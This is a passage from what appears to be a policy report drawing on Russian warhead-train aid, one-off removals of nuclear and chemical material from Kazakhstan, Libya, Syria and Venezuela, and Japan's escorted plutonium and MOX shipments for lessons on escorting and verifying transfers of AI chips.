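These figures can't be turned into a count of warheads. At the first year's average of 80 warheads a train, 598 trains would have carried nearly 48,000, almost twice the estimated Soviet arsenal of 1991. Later trains must have carried fewer, or many warheads must have made more than one journey. If Russia had sent 2,000 warheads a year in 66 trains, for example, each train would have carried about 30. The scorecards record the number of trains, which is also what the Americans could check.

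### What the Americans could check

The 1999 agreement provided for a "facilitating agent", an American contractor that would confirm each journey before the United States paid for it. GeoLogistics did the job first, and Raytheon Technical Services later won the contract. According to Harahan, the contractor monitored the train's movements, calculated the charge from the distance travelled and the published tariff, and recommended payment. The cars stayed sealed and under guard, and the contractor never inspected the cargo.

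Americans probably did not ride with the warheads. Harahan's account does not mention any on board the trains, and the payment system did not require them to be there. In the 1994 airlift of uranium from Kazakhstan, by contrast, American crews flew the cargo out. Harahan does not explain how the contractor followed the trains. A tracking device would have given the contractor fairly independent evidence, but if it used railway documents, it relied on records that the Russian government produced.

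The evidence of a completed shipment therefore showed only that a train had travelled a certain distance, and an empty train on the same route would have earned the same payment. Russia would have gained little from this fraud beyond some money for its railways, and it had plenty of real warheads to move.

The Americans' one worry about the cargo was that they might end up paying to move new warheads out to missile bases. *Beyond Arms Control* mentions a carefully negotiated procedure to prevent this but does not describe its steps. Paying only for journeys towards storage or dismantlement sites would have largely prevented it. But even a perfect procedure would have covered only the trains that the Americans paid for, and their payments left Russia with more of its own money to spend on other trains.

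The United States had firmer rights over the equipment it had donated, because its agreements with Russia let auditors check whether the Russians were using it as intended. According to GAO's *Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2001), auditors had to give 30 days' notice and could visit each project at most three times a year. But they could not enter the sites where Russia kept its warhead transport equipment. Russia brought the railcars elsewhere for them to see and supplied photographs of equipment that stayed at warhead storage sites.

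The American team first met Russian officials and gave them a unique identifier to put in every photograph. Using American-supplied cameras, the officials took the photographs inside the closed site and handed them to the waiting team, which compared them with its inventory. In January 2001 the team accepted a photograph of a super container with the identifier taped to its side as proof that the container was at a storage site.

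A 1997 compromise gave the auditors some further protection against faked photographs when they checked new fencing at storage sites. A camera stayed some distance from the site in a locked box that both sides had sealed. During an audit, the American team leader unlocked the box and gave the camera to a Russian officer, who went to the site, took dated photographs and came back. American officials thought he was unlikely to fake them because the site was remote and he had little time.

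A fresh identifier makes it hard to reuse an old photograph, but it can't prove where the officer took the picture, what was inside the container, or what happened the next day. A photograph of a server rack would have the same limits. It could show a label but not whether the chips behind it worked.

The two governments also argued over the audits. In 2000 the Pentagon planned 23 audits across all the recipient countries but carried out only 14, mainly because of difficulties with Russia over the rules. Seven of the 13 audits planned for Russia did not take place. From 1999 Russia kept audit teams out of sites for eliminating missiles and storing nuclear material, which the Pentagon considered a breach of Russia's obligations. American project managers could usually still visit those sites, so the dispute was partly about who could visit and under what procedure.

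GAO concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably account for at least 95 percent of the programme's spending, using project visits, audits and intelligence. The accounting was weaker for warhead transport, because the transport equipment was at sites with restricted or no access, and equipment at such sites made up most of the remaining 5 percent or less. The figure also measures whether Russia used American aid properly, not what happened to the warheads being moved.

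### Why Russia kept its own guards

Russian ministers had several reasons to take the money. Viktor Mikhailov, the minister of atomic energy, told parliament in 1992 that officials feared an accident during transport or dismantlement, and that the first agreements would bring in about $100 million for a strained budget. Alexei Arbatov, deputy chairman of parliament's defence committee, thought a more persuasive reason was that the American senators had promised aid to Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan if those countries ratified the arms treaties, which would help Russia get its warheads back.

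Mikhailov also assured parliament that he had refused to let Americans monitor any stage of warhead dismantlement. His ministry's technicians would inspect all equipment entering or leaving the country, presumably in part to look for hidden sensors. Some members remained suspicious, and one said that the "only place to find free cheese is a mouse trap".

Russia would have found foreign guards much harder to accept than foreign blankets. The locations of its warhead stores were a state secret, and officials from the two countries had to refer to the sites by number. Anyone who rode a warhead train would have learned where it stopped and how many people defended it. That knowledge would have been valuable to the United States in a war, which Russian planners still had to allow for.

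Maslin thought of the boundary as a "curtain" between the real storage sites and a new training and testing centre at Sergiev Posad, near Moscow, where Americans could come and go fairly freely. After the attacks of September 2001, the Russian government agreed to let Americans visit selected storage sites where they were paying for better security. They could typically visit three times: before the work, halfway through and at the end. The agreement covered the security work at the sites and did not open the trains to inspection.

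American aid rules also left the guarding to Russia, at least in the Energy Department's programme at nuclear material sites. GAO (2007) reported that the department could give Russian guards helmets, winter uniforms and radios, but not weapons, ammunition or pay. A government that funded another country's chip convoys might well face similar restrictions at home. It could then improve the lorries but could not ensure that the guards were paid, and unpaid guards are easier to bribe.

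### How the cooperation ended

Russia needed the money less as its economy recovered. In September 2006 a senior official at Rosatom, the state nuclear agency, said that the country no longer needed American assistance and found it more convenient to pay for its own nuclear security. The Pentagon had no plans for further help with maintaining Russia's transport equipment, because Russia had not asked for any.

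The agreement underlying the programme expired in 2013, and Russia turned down American offers to extend it. *Beyond Arms Control* attributes the refusal largely to the unequal relationship. The Russian Foreign Ministry called the agreement discriminatory and complained that the United States had learned too much about the Russian arsenal. Americans had visited dozens of Russian warhead sites, while Russians had seldom visited American ones. The head of the 12th Main Directorate claimed that the Americans were hiding poor security at home.

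The Pentagon's 2012 scorecard set a target of 829 train shipments by 2017, 231 more than it had funded so far. The 2015 scorecard lists only 619, under a broader heading that may include other cargo. Moon adds that the two sides had explored joint training, exercises and research to keep the relationship going, but that Russia rejected these ideas and neither side had provided enough support.

American officials had already seen donated equipment deteriorate when they lost access to it. The Energy Department finished a security system at one Russian nuclear site in 1998, but Russia barred the department's staff from 1999 until 2002. When they returned, the system was in severe disrepair, and the department spent about $800,000 repairing it. After 2013 the Pentagon had no comparable way to check whether its railcars and containers were still in good condition.

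A chip agreement between the United States and China might avoid some of this resentment if each country sent observers to the other on the same terms. Neither would then be a donor, and a government that excluded the other's observers could expect its own to be excluded. This is only an inference, since the Russian programme never reached that stage.

### Where the two governments' interests met

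Both governments wanted the warheads to arrive. Russia wanted them under its control, and the United States wanted them out of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, safe from thieves and eventually dismantled. The case is therefore relevant mainly to theft and accidents. Even on those risks the evidence is limited. It shows that the equipment arrived and that hundreds of trains ran, but not how many thefts or fires the equipment prevented. Maslin praised the equipment's performance in exercises, but he had asked for much of it.

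The case offers few lessons about a host state that wants to divert its own cargo. If a warhead had stayed behind in a Russian store when its train left, the United States would have lost some money, and the Russian military would still have had the warhead. Diversion would matter far more under a chip agreement. If a government guarded its own convoys and a foreign contractor confirmed only that the lorries had completed their routes, the government could leave a trailer empty, keep the 640 chips that should have been in it, and still receive a clean report.

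Chips are easier to inspect than warheads. Russia had strong reasons to keep its railcars sealed, since a close look at a warhead could reveal how it worked. An inspector can read the serial number on an H100 without learning how to make the chip. Foreign inspectors could therefore count the chips before departure and after arrival, even if the host state insisted on guarding the lorries itself.

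## Case histories of one-off removals: Kazakhstan, Libya and Syria

The American-funded warhead trains ran for more than a decade inside one country. Governments have also organised one-off removals, in which a state gives up a stock of dangerous material and foreigners take it away. Kazakhstan gave up uranium this way in 1994, Libya nuclear equipment in 2004 and Syria chemical weapons in 2014. The draft agreement on AI chips would need a similar operation if a state withdrew and chose to ship its chips abroad. Crews who had never worked together would have to do the job quickly, and probably only once.

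### Kazakhstan, 1994

The collapse of the Soviet Union left highly enriched uranium, the kind suitable for bombs, at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. In an oral history published by ADST (2020), an association that interviews former diplomats, an American recalled that the Kazakhs asked the United States to box up the uranium and take it away quietly, "so that nobody grabs it in the meantime". The US government was reluctant at first. It later moved to buy the material, according to Frontline's *Project Sapphire*.

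The most detailed account is DTRA's *Project Sapphire After Action Report*, a declassified Pentagon document. It puts the cargo at about 2,200 kilograms, including roughly 600 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons. The 1,032 containers, of various shapes and sizes, held uranium as metal chunks, pellets, fuel rods and factory residues. NTI, an American research organisation, gives 581 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the difference may be due to rounding.

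An American team of 31 did the packing. Twenty-five were technicians from a Department of Energy contractor, and the rest included a doctor and three interpreters. They worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, from 14 October to 11 November, and moved everything into 448 standard shipping containers. On average, they processed about 41 of the original containers a day.

Kassenova (2022), in *Project Sapphire*, describes lorries leaving the plant for the local airport at three in the morning. The guards on this leg were presumably Kazakh, though DTRA's report doesn't identify them. US Air Force C-5 transport planes then flew the uranium to Delaware, refuelling three times in the air so they never had to land in a third country. Secure trailers took it on to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, presumably with agents from the forerunner of the US Office of Secure Transportation.

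Because Americans repacked every container, the buyer had an unusually good chance to examine the uranium. Even so, the DNFSB, a federal board that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants, found that the Department of Energy had not analysed the material well enough before Oak Ridge received it. The Department drew up an adequate sampling plan but never carried out the extra sampling. Oak Ridge was to store the uranium under safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear material.

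The team's fieldwork took about six weeks, after a four-day survey in August. DTRA's report gives no cost, but it describes the problems in detail. Planners had ordered five aircraft for the return journey, four to fly in from Turkey and one on standby in Spain. On the day the first were due in Kazakhstan, only three were in Turkey. The duty officer in Washington couldn't explain what had happened to the other two and didn't know that anyone had ordered five. Bad weather, outdated forecasts and mechanical faults then delayed the flights, and the uranium left in two halves on 20 and 21 November.

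Secrecy was poor too. Some technicians phoned home over the local telephone system, and others discussed classified work in the hotel, where foreigners could hear them. One plant employee repeatedly gave the Americans false information. He also led two of them, both wearing respirators, into a building where a container of beryllium and uranium was burning.

These lapses mattered because of their timing. The diplomat in ADST's account pointed out that uranium is easiest to steal once it is safely packed, and the boxed uranium sat in Kazakhstan for nine days before the first half left. Servers are also easier to steal once packed, since thieves would need time to unbolt them from racks but could load a wrapped pallet in minutes. A chip convoy should therefore probably be ready to leave before the packers finish, even if some lorries stand idle.

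According to the Manassas Journal Messenger's *U.S. team assesses unsafe fuel from ex-Soviet country*, two of the Americans at the plant also came across crates labelled for shipment to Iran. Workers claimed that the crates held no weapons-grade uranium, but nobody confirmed the contents, and the shipper disappeared when questions arose about the paperwork. The airlift secured the uranium that Kazakhstan had offered, but it could not show whether anything had left the plant earlier.

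### Libya, 2004

Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Two months earlier, Italy and Germany had intercepted a shipment of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. *Remarks By United States Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham* (2004) presented the announcement as Libya's response to being caught.

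The most sensitive items left first. On the night of 25 January, a US Air Force C-17 with its insignia painted over landed at a former American air base outside Tripoli. According to *A message from Tripoli, Part 4* (Tobey, 2014), Americans, Britons and Libyans spent almost five hours loading 17 pallets of centrifuge rotors, missile guidance sets, documents and uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. The load weighed about 25 tonnes, which was less than 5 percent of everything due to leave, according to Abraham.

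Most of the rest went by sea in March on the *Industrial Challenger*, a US-flagged commercial ship. Tobey puts the total at 1,000 tons in 55 trailer loads, including more centrifuge parts, five Scud missiles and their launchers. Libya's unused highly enriched reactor fuel was to go to Russia under a separate contract.

An American and British team led by Donald Mahley, a US diplomat, inventoried and prepared the March cargo, and Libyan drivers took it to the docks. The Libyan government controlled the roads, and Tobey mentions no guards on them. When the January flight landed in the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration took possession of its cargo and stored it at Oak Ridge.

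The IAEA handled verification. In January, its inspectors inventoried and sealed sensitive items, while the Americans and British provided "logistical support" (IAEA 2004). After the flight, American staff opened the seals with IAEA personnel present, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Inspectors also watched the removal of centrifuge equipment in March. The agency didn't need its own aircraft or guards to follow the cargo, because it had counted and sealed the items before departure and was present when the seals were opened. An inspection body for AI chips could work similarly.

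The whole removal took about three months from Libya's announcement. Neither Tobey nor Abraham gives a cost. Haste forced at least one shortcut with safety rules. The four cylinders of uranium hexafluoride lacked the required certification, so the Department of Energy flew them out under a national security exemption, according to the Federal Register (2004), the US government's official journal.

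Mahley had eight days to load the ship, so he needed about seven trailer loads a day. In the first three days the Libyans delivered only ten. He complained to Musa Kusa, the head of Libyan intelligence, who ordered the roads between the depots and the docks closed to civilian traffic after midnight. The remaining 45 loads arrived in time. The foreign packers and the waiting ship had been of little use until an official who could close the roads decided to help. A government with that much control over its capital's roads can also delay a shipment for as long as it likes.

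The official records disagree about when some items left. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004), issued in May, the centrifuge equipment left between late January and early March. According to an August follow-up with the same title, all of it left in January. The differences look like careless summarising rather than missing cargo. With thousands of serial-numbered chips, though, the same carelessness could make an honest transfer look like a diversion, or hide a real diversion.

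### What Libya had not received, or had not mentioned

Some of the equipment Libya ordered never arrived. It had ordered parts for 10,000 advanced centrifuges from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. It received two complete test machines and many other components, but none of the rotating parts for the larger order. A shipment of equipment for handling uranium hexafluoride also did not reach Libya, and IAEA investigators were still looking for it in August 2004.

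Another container, holding centrifuge components, reached Libya in March 2004, in the middle of the removal. The authorities who seized the rest of the shipment in October 2003 had missed it. Libya told the IAEA about the container, which was reassuring, but it meant that the inspectors learned of it from the country they were inspecting.

The IAEA was not fully confident in Libya's account. Libya said it had handed over every weapon-design document it ever had, and the IAEA wrote in May 2004 that this was "practically impossible" to prove or disprove. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) listed several omissions from Libya's original declaration, including a 1984 meeting with Khan and attempts to buy designs for other nuclear plants. Libya showed inspectors two boxes of these designs on microfiche, but the boxes were not numbered consecutively, which suggested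 that there had been others.

The IAEA concluded that Libya's statements were "not inconsistent" with its findings. The agency uses this phrase when it has too little information to confirm a statement but no credible evidence against it. It was more confident about the material on the register and found that none of it had been diverted.

Libya's chemical weapons are a plainer case of an incomplete declaration. When Mahley's team visited the stockpile, it found mustard agent in plastic jugs, in unguarded warehouses secured only by a padlock. At his insistence, Libya consolidated about ten tons in a desert bunker. But the government that replaced Muammar Gaddafi in 2011 acknowledged chemical munitions that he had never declared. A Danish ship took the last of Libya's chemical ingredients to Germany in 2016 (Davenport, 2016, *Last CW Materials Removed from Libya*), more than 12 years after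 the first flight.

### Syria, 2013–2014

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria then agreed to a Russian-American plan to give up its chemical weapons. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, set up a joint mission with the United Nations to oversee the elimination of these chemicals. Destroying so much inside a country at war seemed too dangerous, so most of it had to leave by sea.

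Syrian personnel packed the chemicals, and Syrian forces guarded the lorries on their way to the port of Latakia. Other governments supplied much of the equipment, including Russian armoured lorries, American satellite locators and Chinese surveillance cameras. At the port, inspectors checked the containers before crews loaded them onto Danish and Norwegian cargo ships. Warships from Denmark, Norway, Russia and China protected the cargo ships at sea, and Britain later sent a frigate. Between loads, the cargo ships waited in international waters.

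The naval escort is an encouraging precedent for joint escorts by rivals. Chinese and Russian crews worked alongside crews from NATO countries, and each navy could watch the cargo ships without letting the others aboard its own ships. A joint escort would be harder to arrange by road, because foreign soldiers would have to enter the host state and share a narrow route with its forces. A compromise for chips might be to use host-state guards on land and a multinational escort for any sea crossing.

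Because of the civil war, inspectors could not always travel on the roads to Latakia, but they could track the containers remotely and check them on arrival. The mission had already used a remote method for a site near Aleppo that was too dangerous to visit. Syrian personnel filmed the site with a sealed camera that recorded the time and position, and inspectors examined the footage afterwards. American auditors had used a similar method at Russian warhead storage sites.

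A locator shows only its own position. If a container of servers stopped at a checkpoint for three hours, someone tracking it remotely would see the stop but not whether soldiers had opened the doors. An intact seal and a matching count at the destination would remove most of the doubt. If the signal were lost for three hours, the inspectors would also have to work out whether a flat battery, a mountain or a jammer had caused the loss, which an observer in the convoy could usually tell them.

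The removal took nearly six months. The first load left Latakia on 7 January 2014, a week after the target date for removing the most dangerous chemicals, and less than 5 percent of the stockpile had gone by the end of the month. Syria blamed the fighting and asked for more protective equipment, while American officials accused it of stalling. Most of the chemicals had left by late April. The last 8 percent, held at a site that the government had said it could not safely reach, left on 23 June. The fighting was real, but the government also had an interest in delay, and inspectors could not travel the roads, so they had little independent evidence of which was holding up the lorries.

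An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, and plants in several countries destroyed most of the rest. Governments contributed ships, lorries and destruction equipment as well as cash, so it would be hard to put a single price on the transport.

The declared chemicals left Syria, but the declaration was incomplete. Syria amended it many times over the following years as the OPCW asked about gaps and inconsistencies. Inspectors found traces of nerve agents at a research site where Syria had declared none. In April 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might be connected to the chemical programme, several times the number he had declared.

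### Venezuela, 2026

The best-documented recent removal is much smaller. In spring 2026 an American-led team took 13.5 kilograms of uranium from RV-1, a Venezuelan research reactor where research had ended in 1991. According to NNSA (2026), American and Venezuelan technicians packed the uranium into a spent-fuel cask less than six weeks after the Americans first visited the site.

The team then escorted the cask 100 miles by road to a port. NNSA doesn't identify the armed guards, if there were any. A specialised British ship carried the cask to the United States, and lorries took it to the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. RTTNews' *US Removes Highly Enriched Uranium From Venezuela's Closed Reactor* (2026) reports that IAEA staff observed throughout and that the job finished more than two years ahead of the original plan. NNSA gives no cost and mentions no problems,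 which is normal for a press release.

The speed of the removal may be due as much to unusual politics as to the technicians' work. The Aviationist's *Highly Enriched Uranium Removed from Venezuela* (2026) places the planning in the period of improving relations that followed Operation Absolute Resolve, an American military operation in Venezuela.

A far harder removal, that of Iran's nuclear material, was under discussion soon afterwards. In mid-June 2026 American officials expected to sign a memorandum ending the war with Iran, but the removal was still to be worked out, according to Shutt (2026), in *Removal of Iranian nuclear materials to be worked out as war*. RFE/RL's *Project Sapphire* reports that Kazakhstan has offered to store Iran's enriched uranium at Ulba, the plant that the Americans emptied in 1994.

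### The cases compared

| Operation | Cargo | Main loads out of the country | Time taken | Road journey in the host state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan, 1994 | 2,200 kg of uranium-bearing material | Flights on two days | About six weeks on site | Plant to local airport |
| Libya, 2004 | About 1,000 tons of equipment and material | One flight and one ship | About three months from the announcement | Libyan drivers, 55 trailer loads by March |
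| Syria, 2014 | About 1,300 tonnes declared | Repeated loads on two cargo ships | Nearly six months from first load to last | Syrian forces, through a war |
| Venezuela, 2026 | 13.5 kg of uranium | One ship | Under six weeks from first visit to packing | 100 miles, with the removal team |

Every host government consented, though for different reasons. Kazakhstan wanted to get rid of its uranium, while Syria was trying to avoid being bombed. Kassenova credits the Kazakh operation above all to "fundamental trust" between the Kazakh and US governments, in a passage that Task & Purpose quotes. The United States and China could not count on such trust in a chip agreement. Syria may be the better precedent for a reluctant host, and the cargo it declared did eventually arrive.

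The small number of loads also helped. Foreigners could watch the loading of one aircraft from start to finish, but with 55 trailers to collect, Mahley depended on the Libyan government to keep them moving. At the earlier illustrative figure of 640 chips a trailer, 55 trailers would hold about 35,000 H100s, roughly a third of the lowest estimate of how many such chips smugglers have taken into China. A large consolidation would therefore involve many more loads than any of these removals, too many for a small foreign team to watch.

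Short campaigns left less time for politics to change, but they also encouraged people to accept arrangements they would not want to repeat, such as the uncertified cylinders in Libya. SIPRI (2023), a study of past disarmament by a Swedish research institute, concludes that inspectors' rights are hard to recover once given up. If observers agreed to miss the first few chip convoys because the schedule was tight, they might have trouble joining later ones.

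None of the removals shows that the government had declared everything it had. A government that planned to keep some of its chips would have good reason to deliver the declared ones promptly and in good order. So although a smooth operation is good evidence of what was shipped, it is only weak evidence that nothing was held back.

The IAEA's checks of Libya's yellowcake, a uranium ore concentrate, suggest how inspectors could do better. Libya declared 6,367 drums, and the foreign producers' documents confirmed the total. Inspectors counted every drum in July 2004, tested 160 randomly chosen ones for uranium, and weighed and sampled 23 more. If 1 percent of the drums had been fakes, the 160 tests would have had about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one, rising to above 99 percent if 3 percent had been fakes.

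This worked because honest suppliers had kept records. Inspectors learned much less about the uranium that Libya bought through intermediaries in 2002, which came without shipping papers and mostly in bottles labelled as something else. As with the yellowcake, inspectors should be able to check chips that companies bought openly from Nvidia or its dealers by comparing a country's declaration with the seller's records before any lorry left. Smuggled chips would be harder to check because, like the uranium bought in 2002, they would probably lack reliable paperwork.

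## Armed sea shipments of plutonium and MOX fuel between Europe and Japan

Japan has brought plutonium home from Europe since 1970, mostly by sea. Since 1999 the plutonium has travelled in mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, made of plutonium and uranium oxides. The United States has had a say in how Japan protects these cargoes, although the ships neither load nor unload there. The American conditions are a useful precedent for AI chips because they came from agreements about supplying nuclear fuel.

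### Why the plutonium went by sea

Used reactor fuel contains plutonium, which reprocessing plants separate out chemically. In the 1970s Japan had too few of these plants and its utilities had little room to store used fuel, so the utilities signed reprocessing contracts with British and French companies. *International Responses to Japanese Plutonium Programs* (Skolnikoff, Suzuki and Oye, 1995) says the contracts probably obliged Japan to take the plutonium back fairly soon after separation. It reports 13 shipments between 1970 and 1979, three of them by air. Each carried 100 kilograms or less, and they attracted little attention.

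Japan wanted to fly the much larger amounts that were due later. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported a plan to airlift 25 tons over 20 years, non-stop over the North Pole. According to WISE, an anti-nuclear group, Japan gave up on aircraft because it could not develop a container that would survive a crash. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May OK Shipping Plutonium by Sea*, the Pentagon had blocked regular sea shipments, arguing that they would be more exposed to terrorists and would tie up American warships as escorts, but by 1988 the Reagan administration was moving to allow them.

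### The American conditions

Much of Japan's nuclear fuel came from the United States or was enriched there. American conditions applied to any plutonium produced from that fuel, even after a French plant had separated it. Milhollin (1988) wrote in *Proposed Nuclear Trade Agreement with Japan* that more than 80 percent of Japan's plutonium was under American control.

At that time Japan needed American consent for each shipment. Milhollin, a law professor, told Congress that in the early 1980s Japan wanted to send 250 kilograms of plutonium from France on a freighter with one or two guards, through the Strait of Malacca, where pirates were active. He said the plan met the international guideline, but the United States held up the shipment until Japanese, American and French warships were ready to escort it. Milhollin opposed a new agreement that would weaken the American power of consent,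 so he had a reason to pick a striking example.

The United States and Japan had signed the new treaty, their *Agreement for Cooperation*, in November 1987. It sets minimum levels of protection according to the amount of material. Two kilograms or more of plutonium must travel under "constant surveillance by escorts" who are in close communication with forces that could help them. For smaller amounts, the sender, carrier and recipient only have to agree on arrangements in advance, including when and where responsibility passes from one to the next.

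An accompanying agreement, reprinted by GAO (1988), replaced case-by-case consent with notice. Before each return shipment of two kilograms or more, Japan had to describe its security measures in writing and state that they followed agreed guidelines. If it did not use this procedure, it still needed American consent. Either government could suspend the arrangement, but only in "the most extreme circumstances" and after consulting the other.

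GAO thought the agreement broke American law, because a single approval would leave the United States with "no effective control" for 30 years. Milhollin objected that the United States could no longer insist on better protection if the threat grew. The Reagan administration valued the stability the agreement would bring to nuclear trade, and Japan could hardly plan decades of fuel supply around permissions that might not come.

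The United States had more influence than the critics expected, at least over the first shipment. According to Skolnikoff and colleagues, the two governments negotiated for more than two years before the United States approved the plan in August 1992. Another GAO report, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1993), describes a plan that covered transport arrangements, threats and contingencies. Six American agencies reviewed it, and the two governments negotiated safety improvements. This came close to a veto in practice, although the text gave the United States no general right to refuse. Both governments expected about 30 more shipments, which probably made them more willing to spend two years on the first.

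French export law required Japan to demonstrate that it needed the plutonium, but Japan had wrongly assumed that American approval would be enough. Skolnikoff and colleagues quote an account of the dispute that describes the French requirement as much tougher than the American one. A shipment of chips that crosses several borders could run into the same problem if each government applies its own test.

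### The voyage of the *Akatsuki Maru*

The Japanese freighter *Akatsuki Maru* left Cherbourg on 7 November 1992 with 1.7 tons of plutonium oxide. Japan's coastguard, then called the Maritime Safety Agency, sent the *Shikishima* to sail with it. The *Shikishima* had 35-millimetre cannon and rapid-fire guns, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Japan's Energy Future Linked to Risky Cargo*.

*Sea Transport of Plutonium by the Akatsuki Maru* (Kubo, Matsushima and colleagues, 1995) gives the shipper's account of the route. The ships rounded the Cape of Good Hope, crossed the Indian Ocean and the Tasman Sea, and went north through the Pacific to Tokai, near Tokyo. They covered 30,000 kilometres without stopping. The voyage took 58 days, according to Time's *The Hottest Import To Hit Japan*.

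The escort crew worked for the Japanese government and guarded Japanese cargo on a Japanese ship. The United States helped monitor the ship's location remotely, which cost it very little because it sent no ships or other equipment. GAO's summary doesn't include what Japan paid. GAO reported that American officials worried about a terrorist attack even though the ship met or exceeded international standards.

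No terrorists attacked, but Greenpeace boats and planes pursued the ship for much of the way. Green Left's *Floating Chernobyl heads for Australia*, a strongly anti-nuclear account, reports that the *Shikishima* rammed a Greenpeace vessel the day after leaving Cherbourg. Guards escorting AI chips would probably meet fewer protesters, but they would still need rules for dealing with people who obstruct a shipment without trying to steal it.

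### Objections along the route

Japan kept the route secret because it feared terrorists, which alarmed the countries that the ship might pass. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Chile, South Africa and Nauru asked Japan to stay out of their territorial waters and to disclose the route and emergency arrangements, according to Down To Earth's *Plutonium power* (1992). The Independent reported that Hawaii and a group of South Pacific islands also opposed the shipment, and that several recent collisions in the Strait of Malacca had added to fears of an accident. All of these places risked damage from an accident, but none would have received any of the electricity.

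Japan replied that the ship would stay 200 nautical miles from other countries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Plutonium Ship to Steer Clear of Land* (1992). This ruled out the Strait of Malacca and the Suez and Panama canals. Japan accepted the longer voyage to calm the objectors but still refused to publish the route. A Japanese official quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1992) admitted that nobody involved had expected so much public attention.

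The legal dispute was over whether coastal states could bar the ships from their exclusive economic zones or only ask them to stay out. These zones extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, and foreign ships can normally sail through them freely. Multinational Monitor's *Deadly Export* (1992), an editorial against the shipments, argued that countries had both the right and the duty to keep plutonium out of their zones. *Sea shipment of Japanese plutonium under international law*, a legal study from the University of Hawaii, concluded that the voyage had violated international law in several respects and also examined who would be liable for damage.

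Skolnikoff and colleagues cite a 1993 US Department of Energy study that found the containers adequate and the risks to the public very low. This reasonably answers fears of an accident, but a small island state would still want to know who would pay if one happened.

Operators have since become somewhat more open. Japan decided to disclose more about later shipments, although Britain and France prevented it from doing so for a cargo of nuclear waste in 1995. PNTL's *Mox fuel transport to Japan* (2025) gave the departure date and general route while that year's ships were still at sea. Coastal states could work out roughly when the ships would pass, but an attacker would still have had to find them.

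### Two armed merchant ships

Once Japan switched to MOX fuel, its government proposed replacing the coastguard escort with two armed British merchant ships. The treaty still required an escort, but officials considered a simpler one adequate because plutonium is harder to extract from MOX, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *MOX shipments to be escorted*. The Japanese government said the United States did not object. In 1995, Skolnikoff and colleagues had thought the United States would probably not relax security for MOX, since international rules put it in the same top category as plutonium powder. The two governments evidently decided that the rules allowed a different kind of escort.

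Pacific Nuclear Transport Ltd (PNTL) owns the ships. On the earlier voyages, one ship carried the fuel and the other escorted it, according to the NZ Herald. The current pair, the *Pacific Heron* and the *Pacific Egret*, have fixed naval cannon and other defences, and PNTL says they escort each other. They carry armed officers from the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, a British police force that guards civil nuclear sites and materials.

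The ships fly the British flag (Yamaguchi, 2016, *Two British ships arrive in Japan to carry plutonium to US*), so they are under British jurisdiction on the high seas. Britain's nuclear regulator oversees their security. The British state owns most of PNTL, and the French nuclear company Orano and a group of Japanese utilities own the rest (World Nuclear News, *Ship modified for transport of used MOX fuel*). British police therefore guard French-made fuel for Japanese customers, under protection rules that the United States helped to write.

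An advantage of this arrangement is that Britain has little reason to steal the cargo, because it already has nuclear weapons and held 38.5 tons of civil plutonium in 1993. Finding a government with as little reason to steal a shipload of AI chips would be harder.

The two ships protect each other from attackers, but they are a weak check on each other's crews. One company operates both, and one police force supplies all the guards, so a corrupt manager could compromise both ships at once. The Civil Nuclear Constabulary's *CNC officers praised after safely escorting MOX shipment to Japan* (2025) mentions no foreign observers on board.

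The table lists the dates and cargoes of the first plutonium voyage under the new treaty and the three latest MOX voyages with published details.

| Left France | Reached Japan | Cargo |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 1992 | January 1993 | 1.7 tons of plutonium oxide |
| 8 September 2021 | 17 November 2021 | 16 MOX assemblies, containing 629 kg of plutonium |
| 17 September 2022 | By 22 November 2022 | 16 MOX assemblies |
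| 6 September 2025 | By 21 November 2025 | 32 MOX assemblies |

An assembly is a bundle of fuel rods loaded into the reactor as a unit. If each assembly in the 2025 cargo held as much plutonium as those in the 2021 cargo, the ships carried about 1.25 tonnes of plutonium. As of June 2026, the 2025 voyage was the most recent MOX shipment to Japan listed in PNTL's press releases. The company doesn't give prices in its announcements, but two specialised ships and their guards spent 70 days at sea on the 2021 voyage to deliver 16 assemblies.

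PNTL calls its safety and security record over 50 years flawless, but the MOX voyages to Japan are too few to show much about the risk of theft. The 2021 voyage was the seventh, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Shipment of MOX fuel from France to Japan* (2021), and there have been at least two since. Even if each voyage had a one in five chance of ending in a loss, there would be a 13 percent chance of nine safe arrivals in a row. PNTL's ships have travelled about five million miles, but mostly with other cargoes, such as used fuel and waste.

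The same two ships collected plutonium from Japan in 2016 and took it to the United States for safekeeping. Martin Forwood, a British campaigner quoted in EcoWatch's *Armed Ships Embark on Secretive Plutonium Mission From Japan to the U.S*, objected that a long sea voyage exposed the plutonium to the people it was supposed to be kept from. Consolidating AI chips in a safer building involves a similar trade-off, because they are easier to steal on the road. The case for moving them is weakest where inspectors could monitor the existing site almost as well.

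### Writing escort rules into chip sales

A government that exports AI chips could make escorted transport a condition of sale. The American conditions on Japan's fuel still applied years later to plutonium in a French port, and an export licence could similarly cover later moves of the same servers. The two-kilogram threshold is also a good model, because a fixed number of chips would make clear which journeys count as "major" transfers, a term the draft agreement does not define.

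Conditions of sale would be less useful for chips already sold without them. They also depend on the buyer needing the seller. Japan relied on the United States to enrich most of its uranium, but China could refuse American transport rules for chips it makes itself. The agreement would have to set the rules for those chips.

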